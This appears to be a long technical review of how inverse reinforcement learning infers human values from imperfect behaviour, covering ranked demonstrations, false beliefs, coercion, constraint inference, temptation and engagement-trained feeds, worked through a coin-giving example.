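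Because scoring costs money, Wu and colleagues asked for scores on only part of the data. One of their methods trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, then imitates the data, weighted by score. The other trains the program without predicting scores, so that a mixture of its behaviour and the bad behaviour matches the whole dataset. They tested both methods on simulated robots. A third of the data came from a fully trained controller and the rest from two half-trained ones, and they scored 20% of it. Both methods beat ordinary imitation by a wide margin. The method without a classifier usually performed better in the end but learned more slowly.

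Both also coped with random errors in the scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scores came from a program that Wu and colleagues had trained in advance on the demonstration data, not from people. A real fan's errors are unlikely to be random, since someone who misunderstands a tactic will mark it down every time it appears. Real scores are also scarce. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) compared its own method with both of these but had no confidence scores, so it used the demonstrator's rescaled reward instead, which a designer trying to find out what someone values doesn't have.

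### Estimating how skilled the person is

Designers can also try to infer quality without any labels, usually by assuming that most demonstrators are good and that bad records will therefore stand out. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, describe two such methods and note that both need a majority of expert demonstrations to identify the anomalous ones. ILEED (Beliaev and colleagues, 2022) estimates each demonstrator's skill while it learns the policy, so a person's record counts for less in situations where that person is clumsy. Any method that measures skill by agreement will rate an error as skill if everyone makes it.

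A robot that can see both the attempt and the result has an easier task. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, split each action into what the person tried to do and whether it worked:

P(next situation | action) = the sum, over success and failure, of P(next situation | outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The first factor describes the physical world, and the second describes the person's capability. Someone who drops an object while trying to pick it up gives evidence that they want it and that they are bad at picking up such things. The robot counts successes and failures for each action. If both counts start at one and the robot then sees three successes and one failure, it estimates the chance of success at 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

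Lee and colleagues tested this with 28 people who worked with a robot on a shopping task. Only the person knew the shopping list, neither could pick up every item, and they couldn't discuss it. The team earned more reward with the capability model, and there was some evidence that people trusted the robot more. In the coin example, the method would work well when the coins fall down the drain, because the robot could see the person reach towards the stranger. But a log of only where the coins ended up would make it look as if the person had thrown money away.

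### Failed attempts and rankings

If somebody labels the failures, a learner can use them as examples of what to avoid. Brown and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It looks for a policy whose average features match those of the successful attempts and differ from those of the failed ones. Suppose the features are the coins the person loses and the coins the stranger gains. A successful gift scores ten on both, while a gift that falls into the drain scores ten on the first and zero on the second. The difference shows that the person's goal was for the stranger to gain coins. Successful gifts alone couldn't show this, because the two features always appear together in them.

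This depends on the designer having listed the right features. An earlier method, from 2011, required people to label the failed attempts and sort them into those that overshot the target and those that fell short.

Rankings ask for less. Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, needs only a list of recordings from worst to best, and trains a neural network to give each situation a reward so that better recordings have higher totals. For two recordings A and B with total rewards R(A) and R(B),

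P(B ranks above A) = exp(R(B)) ÷ [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

T-REX models the ranking of two recordings with the Boltzmann formula, setting beta to 1. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition. A single pair of unequally ranked recordings rules out that reward. The reward network also learns from bad recordings which situations to avoid. To get enough training examples from a short ranked list, T-REX compares many random fragments of the recordings.

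For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used T-REX to infer a reward from 12 recordings of a half-trained program playing, then trained a new program on that reward. The new program beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best recording. In Hero it scored nothing, and in Pong the inferred reward was higher for long games that nobody clearly won or lost. With recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best person in three games out of five.

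The rankings in those tests came from the true game scores. When online workers ranked the recordings instead, they agreed with the scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. The errors in that test came from randomly swapping neighbours in the list, so it gives little evidence about rankings by people who share a misconception.

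Rankings are especially useful for accidents because the person can make them afterwards. Suppose the owner of the fallen purse compares that evening with one on which they kept their coins, and prefers the evening when the stranger got them. If the owner ranks evenings as noisily as they make choices, this raises the learner's probability that the owner cares from 0.50 to 0.86, just as a deliberate gift would. The learner doesn't need to know whether the transfer was an accident, because the ranking, like Aristotle's test of regret, concerns the outcome rather than the act. But it has to be the owner's ranking. Brown and colleagues could give their workers a description of each game's goal, but no such description exists for what somebody values.

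Researchers still use the method. *TROFI* (2025) applies it to large datasets of recorded behaviour. It ranks a small subset, learns a reward from the ranking and uses that reward to label the rest. This greatly reduces the ranking needed, but an error in the learned reward affects every record it labels.

People usually improve with practice, so a designer can sometimes rank recordings of their behaviour by date. T-REX did about as well on most of its simulated robot tasks when Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings this way. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, look for the reward that best explains how a learner's behaviour changes, assuming that each change goes in the direction that increases reward fastest. Their example is a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would never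 enter, and so shows an observer which ones to avoid. They tested the method only in simulation. Both approaches would mislead a designer about someone whose behaviour is getting worse, as when a habit turns into a compulsion.

### Situational confidence

All these methods assume that the learner's set of possible explanations includes the right one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that checks this assumption by estimating beta together with the person's values, whereas most learners fix beta in advance. Beta comes out high for any set of values that makes the person's behaviour look purposeful. If the behaviour looks random under every set, beta comes out low for all of them, which suggests that the person cares about something the robot's model leaves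 out. Bobu and colleagues call the estimated beta *situational confidence*.

The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), a probability for each combination of values θ and rationality β, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each demonstration:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(demonstration | θ, β) × old b(θ, β)

Here θ is a list of weights on features such as the distance from the table. The weights need a fixed overall size because behaviour depends only on the product of beta and the reward. In the experiments, the robot compared 19 sets of weights and nine values of beta from 0.01 to 100.

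The coin example shows this on a small scale. The learner considers a caring and an indifferent person, each with beta at 0.2 or 0, and gives the four combinations equal probability. Suppose the person hands over the coins in five meetings out of ten. With beta at 0.2, a caring person would do so about seven times and an indifferent one about once, so neither fits well. The probability that beta is 0 rises from 0.50 to 0.86, while the probability that the person is caring rises only to 0.56. Since the learner can't explain this behaviour, it should ask the person.

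In the demonstration tests, twelve people each guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

- When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with high confidence. The other two passed too close to it, which lowered the confidence when the robot combined all 12.
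- When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model didn't include, the robot spread its belief evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of beta.
- When people did the same from a different starting position, some of their paths also avoided the laptop. The robot concluded from these, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop.
- When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually. The best path by the robot's measure drops to the table at once, so sensible demonstrations looked noisy. One demonstration was often unclear, but all 12 together gave the right answer.

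Bobu and colleagues also adapted the method to people who push the arm while it is moving. The robot compares each push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so the robot learns from it. A sideways push that happens to lower the cup is inefficient, which suggests that the person wanted something else, and the robot hardly changes its estimate. People often changed more than one feature by accident, so the robot estimates its confidence separately for each feature.

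In a test with 12 people, the robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. In one task of each pair, the robot's model included the feature that people had to correct, and in the other it didn't. The version that estimated beta made significantly smaller errors than a version with a fixed beta when the feature was missing, but the two did not differ significantly when it was included. Participants reported having less to undo with the version that estimated beta.

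Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a robot with the wrong model may still explain the person's behaviour fairly well and treat the rest as slight noise, as it did with the laptop. They expect this to be worse in richer models, where some wrong explanation nearly always fits, and the only remedy they suggest is more data of more varied kinds. Even a simple model can fail this way. If an indifferent person has a hole in their pocket and drops ten coins at the stranger's feet in each of ten meetings, the small coin learner assigns 0.98 to "caring" and 0.96 to the higher beta, and it is most confident when the accident never varies.

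Low confidence also has several possible causes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing value from a wrong model of how people choose. A one-off slip can look the same too. The robot should ignore the person if they slipped, but not if they are acting on a value it doesn't know about. Stopping to ask is reasonable in either case, and Bobu and colleagues suggest it for people and robots who work on a task together.

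### Acts based on false beliefs

A tennis player who hits the ball into the net may have played exactly the stroke they intended and misjudged what it would do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, argue that much apparently poor behaviour is like this. It is close to optimal given what the person believes about the world, and those beliefs are wrong. Their model is still Boltzmann, but it values each action by the results that the person expects:

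P(action a in situation s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = the average of [R + γV(s′)] over the situations s′ that the person expects to follow

R is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next situation, and γ is the discount factor. Ordinary IRL assumes the person expects the real consequences of their actions. Reddy and colleagues instead treat those expectations as unknown and estimate them.

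In one experiment, simulated people moved around a small grid with scrambled controls, so that "left" might move them down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn what these people wanted. When the learner first estimated how each person thought the controls worked, it inferred their rewards accurately.

They then asked 12 people to land a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander. Most crashed repeatedly, and played as though they underestimated gravity. The method estimated that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. A program used this estimate to work out where each person was trying to go, and fired whichever thruster would take them there in the real game. With this help, people landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. When asked whether their intended actions were carried out, they gave an average rating of 2.75 out of 7 without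 help and 5.25 with it.

The method needs at least one task, and preferably several, where the designer already knows what the person wants. With only one, the learner can explain any behaviour by assuming the person thinks every action leads directly to the goal. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, and Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, and in the harder tasks it represented them with at most seven numbers. People who know the rules but can't calculate fast enough may appear to hold false beliefs.

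Methods that treat mistakes as noise fail when the mistakes come from a false belief, because the same mistake repeats. Suppose an indifferent visitor thinks the coins are worthless tokens. Keeping and giving are both worth 0 to them, so they hand over the coins in about 50 meetings out of 100. An indifferent person who understood the coins would do so about 20 times, accidents included, and a caring one about 68 times. The mixture model therefore gives a probability above 0.999 that the visitor is caring. Lowering beta to 0.144 or weighting the records leads to the same conclusion. These methods treat mistakes as independent across meetings, so that they average out, and each new meeting therefore makes the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

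A learner that gives a prior probability of just 0.01 to the visitor misunderstanding the coins does far better. After the same 100 meetings, it is 97% sure of the misunderstanding, and the probability it gives to the visitor being caring is 0.52, close to where it started. But the designer had to think of the misunderstanding beforehand. Otherwise, a task with a known goal may still reveal it. Nearly everyone wants to pay as little as possible for bread, so a visitor who tips out ten coins for a one-coin loaf is probably wrong about the coins.

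## Coerced and constrained acts

A robbery victim knows what ten coins are worth and hands them over on purpose, so the methods for accidents and false beliefs don't help. The learner's mistake is about what would have happened if the victim had refused. A threat makes an option worse, while a constraint, such as a locked door or a physical disability, removes it.

Both fit into the Boltzmann formula. If h(c) is the harm the person expects for choosing option c, then

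P(c | r, C) = exp(beta × [r(c) − h(c)]) ÷ [the sum of exp(beta × [r(c′) − h(c′)]) over every option c′ in C]

A constraint removes an option from C, and so from the sum. A threat leaves the option in the sum but lowers its reward by h. As h grows, the option's contribution shrinks towards zero, so a severe threat has nearly the same effect as a constraint.

### The robbery

Suppose the stranger has a knife and beta is still 0.2. The person thinks being hurt would be as bad as losing 10 coins, or 100 coins in a worse robbery.

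| Cost of refusing | Indifferent person hands over | Caring person hands over | Belief in "caring" if they hand over | Belief in "caring" if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no threat) | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 100 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

When refusing costs 10, the indifferent person loses 10 either way and hands over the coins half the time. The caring person gains 5 by handing them over and loses 10 by refusing, so they hand them over 95% of the time. The learner's probability that the person is caring is therefore 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50) = 0.66. When refusing costs 100, both kinds of person almost always give in, so the learner should stay at 0.50. A learner that doesn't know about the knife arrives at 0.86 in both robberies.

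More data doesn't correct this error, because how often the person hands over the coins depends on −10 + 10w + h, so a threat of 10 has the same effect as adding 1 to w. After enough of these robberies, the learner will estimate w at 1 for the indifferent person and 2.5 for the caring one.

The robbery does reveal something about the victim. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which applies a theory of human well-being to AI systems, notes that threats work only when they concern something a person values. A learner might already know that the victim is indifferent to strangers, and think it equally likely that the victim fears the knife as much as losing 10 coins or as much as losing 100. Seeing the victim surrender once would then raise the probability of the greater fear from 0.50 to 0.67.

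People often make a similar mistake about each other. In classic social psychology experiments, people who knew that a speaker had been assigned a position still tended to think the speaker believed it. Most researchers call this an error, but *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* questions whether it is one. The middle row of the table shows why that depends on how strong the pressure is. After a weak threat, even a perfectly rational observer leans towards "caring", so the only mistake is leaning as far as 0.86.

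### Refusing a threat

The last column of the table looks strange because the more a person risks by refusing, the more selfish they look under the model. Someone who keeps their coins has a 0.23 chance of being caring when refusing is free, but only a 0.09 chance when refusing costs 10.

This happens because the model includes only one reason to refuse, saving the coins. Real people also refuse because they won't be bullied, because they don't want to encourage robbers, or because they think the knife is a toy. A learner that leaves out these motives attributes every refusal to indifference to the stranger. At a cost of 100, it gives an indifferent person about a one in 65 million chance of refusing, and a caring person an even smaller one. The 0.05 looks confident, but it comes from comparing two nearly impossible explanations, and the sensible conclusion is that the model is missing something.

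Suppose half of all people, caring or not, value standing up to a threat as much as 20 coins. After a refusal at a cost of 10 coins, the learner assigns probability 0.76 to the person being one of these resisters, and 0.34 instead of 0.09 to the person being caring. The learner should also distinguish concern for the robber from concern for other strangers, since a person who would happily give ten coins to a beggar may not care at all about a man holding a knife. If caring and indifferent people feel the same about the robber, they refuse equally often, so refusal is no evidence about their concern for anyone else.

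Economists add a similar term to their reward models to explain why people refuse unfair deals. In bargaining experiments, people often reject a lopsided split of money even though rejection leaves them with nothing. Under a model of pure self-interest, this is a mistake. A standard alternative subtracts a penalty for ending up with less than the other person. If someone offers you two of ten coins, and the penalty is half a coin for each coin of the gap between you, the offer is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so rejecting it, which is worth 0, is better. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* uses a reward of this kind to model people who learn from a teacher's reactions which offers to reject. With such a term in the model, a refusal is evidence of how much someone minds unfairness.

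### When the learner has the wrong list of options

The robbery is an example of choice-set misspecification. Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by whether the learner's list leaves out options the person had, adds options the person lacked, or does both. They also asked whether the person could have taken the best option on either list.

Freedman and colleagues tested each kind of error on four simulated 20-by-20 grids. The simulated person started in the top left corner and had up to 35 moves to reach a goal in the bottom right, with lava on some squares. The learner knew the value of the goal but had to infer how the person felt about lava and about each extra move. For every kind of error, the researchers drew six random pairs of path lists per grid and had the person choose the best path on their own list. They then compared a learner that had the person's list with one that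 had the wrong list.

| Could the person take the best option? | Error in the learner's list | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

A negative number means that the wrong list happened to help. The table has no row for a person who couldn't take the best option paired with a learner that only leaves options out, because such a learner has no options that the person lacked. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most errors didn't change what the learner did. The averages differ because a few errors caused large losses, up to 24.7.

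The losses of 0.04 and −0.04 cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must. Suppose the person has a long list and the learner has a short one, and the best option is on both. If we swap the lists, the person still makes the same choice, so the learner now gains by using the long list whatever it lost by using the short one. A designer who is equally likely to make either mistake therefore loses nothing on average. But someone who has misread a particular person can still lose, and the result doesn't apply when the best option was out of the person's reach.

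In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues tested a more realistic error. To many people, "goal" means the place where you finish, so their simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. All of these were long and crossed lava. The learner also considered a path that avoided lava and never reached the goal, and assumed that the person had rejected it. The learner drew badly wrong conclusions about the person's values and lost 0.666 in reward.

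The last row of the table is the most serious case because the person's choice can be the worst option on the learner's list. In one example, the person can choose between only two paths, both poor, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list contains that path and several shorter ones with less lava, so the learner infers that the person prefers lava and longer paths.

A learner makes this kind of error when it watches someone who is indifferent to strangers being robbed. The victim must hand over the coins or be hurt, but the learner thinks the choice is between handing them over and walking away unhurt. The victim would rather have walked away, but the learner concludes from the handover that they care about strangers. If the victim does care about strangers, and would rather give than walk away, the same conclusion is correct by luck.

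### Assuming that people had fewer options

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a large list of options, because added options did little harm when the best option was available to the person. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for the opposite. They imagine someone using a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have moved the arm in any way will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

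Jonnavittula and Losey compare the worst that can happen when the robot's list of the person's options is too long or too short, assuming that the person always picks the best option they have. If the list is too long, it may include something the person would have preferred but couldn't do. In the worst case, the robot then rules out the person's true values and becomes certain of the wrong ones. If the list is too short, the worst case is that it contains only what the person did. Any set of values is consistent with choosing the only option, so the robot learns nothing.

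The two papers also disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a list of options that is too long can only make the robot overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues found that adding options tended to make their learner underconfident. The proof assumes that the person chooses perfectly. When the person chooses less perfectly, the effect can reverse, as in the first section, where the extra option of giving five coins slightly lowered the belief in "caring".

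For coercion, the shorter list of options is safer. The learner has to remove "keep the coins and walk away", because the victim didn't have that option. If refusing carries a penalty of 10 and the learner adds "keep the coins and get hurt" without removing the other option, the probability it assigns to "caring" goes from 0.86 to 0.87. A list containing only "hand over the coins" gives 0.50, which is right for a severe threat but too cautious for a mild one.

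The robot still needs a way to write the list. It could wait for the person to demonstrate everything they can do, but people who are trying to show the right thing rarely show the wrong one. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and beta is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that they will flip it even once in 50 demonstrations. Their method instead starts from what the person did and generates alternatives that are similar or easier:

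- the same movement with small random errors
- a similar movement that needs fewer joystick commands
- a similar movement in which the commands change less often

These alternatives spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

Ten students used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks that they physically couldn't demonstrate properly. The method estimated their aims more accurately than one that assumed they could do anything and one that considered only random errors. The students also rated it higher. But its settings may need adjusting for each environment, and the study tested only physical limits.

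In a robbery, the method's result would depend on which alternatives it generated. Giving five coins is similar to giving ten and costs less. A learner that compares only those two options reaches a belief of 0.70 in "caring", because it doesn't account for the fact that the robber would have refused five.

### Inferring constraints from behaviour

A learner can try to infer what was missing from the list instead of guessing the list itself. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes this as the counterpart of IRL. The learner already knows the reward function and uses the person's behaviour to find the constraint.

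Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a general model of a task and look for constraints that would explain what people did. A general model of driving might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h, while drivers on a particular road never exceed 100. A constraint can forbid a place, an action or some feature of the situation. They apply the Boltzmann formula to whole paths and sum over only the paths that the constraints allow. Forbidding paths that nobody took makes this sum smaller, which makes the paths people did take more probable. The best constraint therefore forbids the paths with the highest total probability under the general model, without forbidding any that people took.

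Taken to its limit, this rule would forbid everything people hadn't done. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next one hardly improves the fit. The constraints chosen this way explain at least 63% as much as the best possible set of the same size.

In a test with 16 volunteers, a reward function was learned from walks across an empty room, and more walks were recorded after an obstacle was put in the middle. From the change in behaviour, the method correctly inferred that something was blocking the centre of the room, but it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. It can also miss real constraints that forbid something nobody wanted to do anyway.

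In the coin example, the method would have to treat the threat as a ban on refusing. Suppose the learner knows that someone is indifferent and sees them hand over the coins in all ten meetings. Without a threat, the chance of this is below one in a billion, while a ban explains it perfectly. But a single refusal would rule out the ban, because the method assumes that nobody ever breaks a constraint. Victims of mild threats sometimes refuse, so a learner should represent a threat as a penalty for refusing rather than a ban.

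Two recent methods learn constraints without examples of people breaking them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that looks for informative demonstrations, and it worked on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, then generates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward. The expert didn't do this, which the method treats as evidence that something forbade it. On simulated robots, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that work from fixed records, some of which need data from robots that broke the rules. Learning without violations would matter for studying threats, because nobody should have to defy a robber to provide training data.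 But the main version of the second method assumes a known reward function, and its demonstrators are close to optimal.

That assumption is the main obstacle to using these methods on human values. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour, so methods usually take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the behaviour. With the coins, an indifferent person facing a threat of 10 behaves exactly like a person with w = 1 facing no threat. A learner that selects the smallest set of constraints will infer that there was no threat and that the victim is generous.

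### Noticing a threat that the learner can't see

Scobee and Sastry's experiment suggests that a learner could get round this problem by first learning a person's values in ordinary conditions. Suppose the learner knows from many safe evenings that someone is indifferent, and thinks that there is a severe threat at one street corner in twenty. If the person hands over the coins at one corner, the learner's probability of a threat there rises from 0.05 to 0.31. It rises to 0.79 after a second transfer at that corner and 0.97 after a third. The same three transfers from a caring person raise it only to 0.12, because that person would often have given without a threat.

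When the learner has no earlier record, it can compare different people, since a threat pushes them all the same way. If half the population is caring and half is indifferent, about 42 people in 100 hand over the coins without a threat, so the chance that ten different people in a row would do so unthreatened is about one in 5,000. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, sorting unlabelled paths into groups with different preferences and looking for constraints that all the groups share.

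On a small simulated grid where some travellers preferred grass, others preferred rocks, and nobody could cross water, the method recovered the constraints with an error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But a version that assumed everyone had the same preferences did almost as well, so little of the improvement came from separating the groups. The method also marked some safe squares as forbidden because nobody had visited them, and it can't represent rules that people sometimes break.

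Ten people might also all give coins because the stranger is obviously starving. Their later behaviour can help the learner distinguish between the explanations. People tend to avoid threats, so if those who gave coins at a corner then start taking a longer way home, the learner should suspect a threat. This is only a clue, because some generous people also avoid places where others ask them for money.

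A refusal can expose a threat more directly, because a learner that sees someone keep their coins and get stabbed has seen an outcome that wasn't on its list. Freedman and colleagues say a robot should fall back on some safe behaviour when it observes a choice it thought impossible. But effective threats produce few refusals. Estimating beta, as Bobu and colleagues do, wouldn't reveal the threat either, because someone who always hands over the coins looks like a very consistent giver.

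There appears to be no published test of inverse reinforcement learning on people acting under threat. Scobee and Sastry's volunteers walked around an obstacle, and Jonnavittula and Losey's students struggled with a joystick, but nobody coerced either group. Researchers could run a harmless test by paying people to play the coin game with a partner who can fine them for keeping the coins. They could hide the fines from the learner and check its estimate of w against the same people's choices in games without fines.

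## Habits and compulsions

Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit knows what a cigarette is, and nobody is forcing them to light it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to show that a learner can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. Because the smoker has smoked consistently for a long time, a Boltzmann learner will conclude that they like smoking. It will draw the same kind of conclusion about a person who hands coins to anyone who asks because they always have, or who clicks on a headline before thinking about it. All of these people act freely, but they may later disown what they did.

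### Walking past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they count as 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. After those 30 days, they change their mind and take the $100. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that only exponential discounting, in which every step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, avoids such reversals.

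In the main example, Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but ends up eating at a donut shop on the way. An identical donut shop was closer to where she started, so she would have gone there if she had wanted donuts all along, and she would have kept walking if she had preferred the café. A learner that assumes people make random errors around the best choice can only treat her walk as a mistake.

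Discounting explains it, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −4 one step later, when she regrets them, and the café is worth 12 both on arrival and one step later. The donut shop on her route is three steps from the start, the café is five, and k = 1.

| Where Alice is | Value of donuts on her route | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.7 | 3.7 |
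| One step before the donut shop | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| At the door of the donut shop | 8.0 | 7.0 |

When she sets off, the other donut shop, two steps away, is worth 2.3 to her, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop on her way, the donuts are worth 10 − 4 ÷ 2 = 8 and the café is worth 12 ÷ 3 + 12 ÷ 4 = 7, so she goes in.

Alice is *naive*, meaning that she expects her later self to weigh things as she does now. Beth has the same preferences but is *sophisticated*, so she predicts that she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route is seven steps long, it is worth 2.8 to her at the start, which beats both donut shops. The model describes both women with the same formula:

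P(action a at delay d) ∝ exp(α × EU(a, d))

EU(a, d) = U(a) ÷ (1 + kd) + the average of EU(a′, d + 1) over the next actions a′ that the person expects to take

U is the reward without discounting, and α plays the same role as beta. A naive person predicts their next action using delay d + 1, while a sophisticated person uses delay 0, the delay they will actually use when they make that choice.

The learner starts with a range of possible rewards, beliefs, values of k and α, and types of planner, and updates them all together by Bayes' rule. If it already knew k and the value of donuts, and Alice made no random errors, it could work out from her walk that the café is worth between about 15 and 27 in total, against 6 for donuts. If the café were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the donuts. The learner can therefore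 infer from a visit to a donut shop that the visitor prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human judges, who recognised temptation more easily when they knew what the character did without it. The 120 people who had already seen the character choose the café twice rated temptation the most plausible explanation for a walk like Alice's. Another 71 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's without that history, and they more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference. Some, for example, thought the character didn't know about the nearer donut shop.

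In the last test, a character chose donuts on two trips out of three. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 54% of 50 judges agreed. The judges were close to evenly split, given the margin of error of 7 points, but a learner that doesn't model temptation infers a preference for donuts. The judges' answers are also a weak standard, because nobody knows what a cartoon character really wants. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

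### Feeds trained on automatic behaviour

Social media companies have the same problem. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will click, like or linger on, and show those first. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that the less thought people put into such behaviour, the more the resulting data will misrepresent them. They tested this on people's tendency to favour their own group, which psychologists find is stronger in snap decisions.

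In a laboratory experiment, 981 people each picked four films from 42 that strangers had recommended. Agan and colleagues attached names to the recommendations at random, so that only the name signalled the recommender's race and gender. Some people had five minutes and a fast clock that showed milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slow clock. People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for people with plenty of time. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same new people.

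The researchers also studied two real algorithms on Facebook. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly, and People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more carefully. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see the posts from people among the first 60 posts in their feed, while interviewers noted the apparent race of each poster. In India, 200 users did the same, and the researchers defined groups by religion.

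| Setting | Places gained by own-group items, more automatic choices | Places gained, more deliberate choices |
|---|---|---|
| Films, 981 people | 2.7 | about 1 |
| Films, 753 white men | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Facebook, United States | 1.19 (News Feed) | none detected (People You May Know) |
| Facebook, India | 1.11 (News Feed) | none detected (People You May Know) |

The Facebook figures compare items that users rated equally, so they measure favouritism that the users didn't report wanting. Posts from users' own group made up 44.7% of their ten favourite posts, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten posts they had most recently reacted to.

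This evidence is suggestive but has gaps. The white men in the second film experiment showed no significant favouritism, and the hurried ones showed slightly less than the others. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages away the randomness in individual choices, so even a faint tendency can determine its rankings. That explains how an algorithm can magnify a bias, but it doesn't show that hurrying caused the bias. The two Facebook algorithms also differ in ways other than how carefully people use them. Users rated suggested friends by how familiar they were, which isn't the same as how much they wanted to add them.

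For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The comparison matters because a feed might be full of angry tweets only because the user chose to follow angry people.

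The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of answers). They also made users feel worse about their political opponents. Users still rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated only its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what these users wanted in general, but a poor one for content that provoked them. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the study covered only one point in time.

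### Predicting behaviour and inferring minds

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of these failures. It describes an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and has decided to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders bigger ones. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

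Kleinberg and colleagues call it an *inversion problem* when a designer wants to know a mental state but has data only on the behaviour it produced. They compare the designer to a submarine commander, who can turn echoes into distances only by knowing how sound travels through water. More behavioural data alone doesn't solve the problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann also argue. Companies can easily miss a failure to infer the mental state, because they usually score an algorithm on how well it predicts behaviour.

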